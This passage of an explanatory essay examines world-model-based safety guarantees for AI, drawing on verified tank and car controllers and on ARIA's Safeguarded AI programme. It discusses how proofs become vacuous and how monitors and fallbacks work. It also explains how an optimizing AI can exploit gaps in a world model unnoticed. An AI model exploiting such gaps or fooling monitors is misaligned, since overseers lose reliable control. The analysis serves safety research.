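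Another reply is that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work. But a model that is good enough to find one working plan may not be accurate enough to support a guarantee, which has to cover every plan that passes the check. An AI's implicit knowledge of people may also be impossible to write down in a form that anyone can audit.

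Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then dispute them one by one. This is an advantage over testing alone, even if the model is imperfect.

They also point to narrow tasks that need little modelling, such as a login system that nobody can enter without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain listed pathogens. The synthesizer only has to recognize the listed sequences, which requires no model of the human body. It offers no protection against dangerous sequences missing from the list.

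Hatfield-Dodds likes verified tools but doesn't consider them a substitute for other work on AI safety. He also expects that people who offer such tools in place of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors.

### What carries over from tanks and cars

Work on differential dynamic logic shows what goes wrong with proofs even when the equations are simple, and we should expect the same problems with proofs about AI systems. It can't settle whether good world models of society are possible.

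Any guarantee will be conditional, so the claim "this AI is provably safe" is incomplete without the world model, the starting conditions and the period that the proof covers. The tank's assumptions fit on one page, but the list for an AI that manages a hospital would be much longer and take much more work to check.

Assumptions can make the proof vacuous. Suppose the world model for a medical chatbot assumes that users always ask a doctor before they act on its advice. A chatbot that recommends poison is then safe in the model. The checks that Selvaraj and colleagues developed for cars should help here:

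- Replace the AI with one that gives arbitrary advice. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on what the AI does.
- Add a user who follows the advice immediately. If the proof now fails, it relied on users being careful.

These checks need no new mathematics, but I don't know of any tests of them on a world model of people, so using them here is only a proposal.

A guarantee about the real system also needs a known limit on how far the system can deviate from the model, as the tank's prediction monitor did. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI and watching for signs that the world model is wrong, but without such a limit the warning may come too late. They also propose keeping a range of possible models, but like the candidate models described earlier, this works only if one of them is right.

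Finally, a monitor needs a fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system because nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. Their example backup for a self-driving car has fewer safety rules and a world model with weaker assumptions. The icy road example shows why weaker assumptions matter, since braking failed there by relying on the same wrong assumption as the normal controller.

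They also suggest approving an AI only for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down safely. This resembles the prediction monitor, which guarantees safety for one cycle at a time.

### What does not carry over easily

The tank's model relies on water not appearing from nowhere, and the car's model relies on the definitions of speed and acceleration. There are no equally reliable equations for how a rumour spreads or how a patient's immune system reacts to a new drug. Engineers can allow for this ignorance by including a wider range of behaviours in the model, but too wide a range makes a safety proof impossible. For example, no dose is provably safe if the model allows a drug to have any effect from cure to death.

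The timescales also differ. A reading two seconds later shows whether the tank follows its model, but a drug's side effects may take years to appear, too late for a monitor to prevent them.

Many AI systems also lack an obvious safe stop. The tank can drain and the car can brake, but shutting down an AI that balances a power grid might cause the blackout that the specification forbids. If the AI outputs information, such as a recipe for a toxin, stopping the AI after someone has read it is too late. The output has to be checked before release, so the check depends entirely on the world model's prediction.

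The hardest difference may be that an AI searches for the best plan. Suppose the tank holds 0.5 litres, the model permits inflows of up to 0.25 litres per second, and the real inflow is 10 per cent higher than the model assumes. If a controller picks a permitted inflow at random, the tank overflows after two seconds in about 9 per cent of cases. A controller that fills the tank as fast as possible always picks 0.25, so the tank always overflows, reaching 1.05 litres. The choice that looks best is at the edge of what the model allows, where errors matter most, so the controller can cause an overflow without bad intentions or any information about the error.

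The same thing can happen with any world model. If it wrongly rates ten of a thousand plans as both safe and extremely profitable, a random choice picks one of them 1 per cent of the time, while an optimizer that relies on the model picks one every time. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifications must be very accurate when a strong optimizer works against them, and this seems just as true of world models.

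Like reactive synthesis algorithms, a capable AI could find a gap in the model through search without anyone noticing. Safety margins help against errors of a known size, but it's less clear what helps against errors of unknown size in a model that a clever system is searching.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, set out to try this approach in practice with its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI act only with such a guarantee. The hoped-for applications included energy networks and clinical trials.

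ARIA announced a change of direction in November 2025, in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. It cancelled the £18 million part of the programme for developing specialized AI systems and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Projects already under way continue, including one on supply chains for medicines.

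ARIA attributes this to the speed of AI progress. It had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and now considers that hope refuted. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Neither reason is evidence that guarantees for physical systems failed, but the programme will now produce less evidence about such guarantees.

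Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. The thing to be proved safe is a program, so the world model can be much smaller and mostly has to describe the hardware and what an attacker can do. Ammann also cites a precedent, an American research programme in which formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter.

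ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* opened its current call for proposals on 4 September 2026, according to its funding page. Teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, state their assumptions about attackers, and work in eight-week cycles. A separate team will then attack each result. This is a good way to look for wrong assumptions, because attackers can try things the model leaves out.

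The thesis still includes physical systems as a later goal, and it describes a familiar design with a main controller, a runtime monitor, a backup controller and a guarantee for the combination. For scientific models of climate, epidemics or the economy, Ammann writes that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is a sensible concession, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the system it describes.

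Most of the 2025 and 2026 papers on Ammann's reading list address other parts of the problem, such as AI that finds mathematical proofs or ways to turn a programmer's intentions into a formal specification. The guarantees that Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff derived for models fitted to data come closer to a world model with a guarantee. They cover pendulums, a quadrotor and a robot arm, and hold only while conditions stay the same.

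ARIA will tell applicants by 30 November 2026 whether they have won funding. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications beyond cybersecurity before then.
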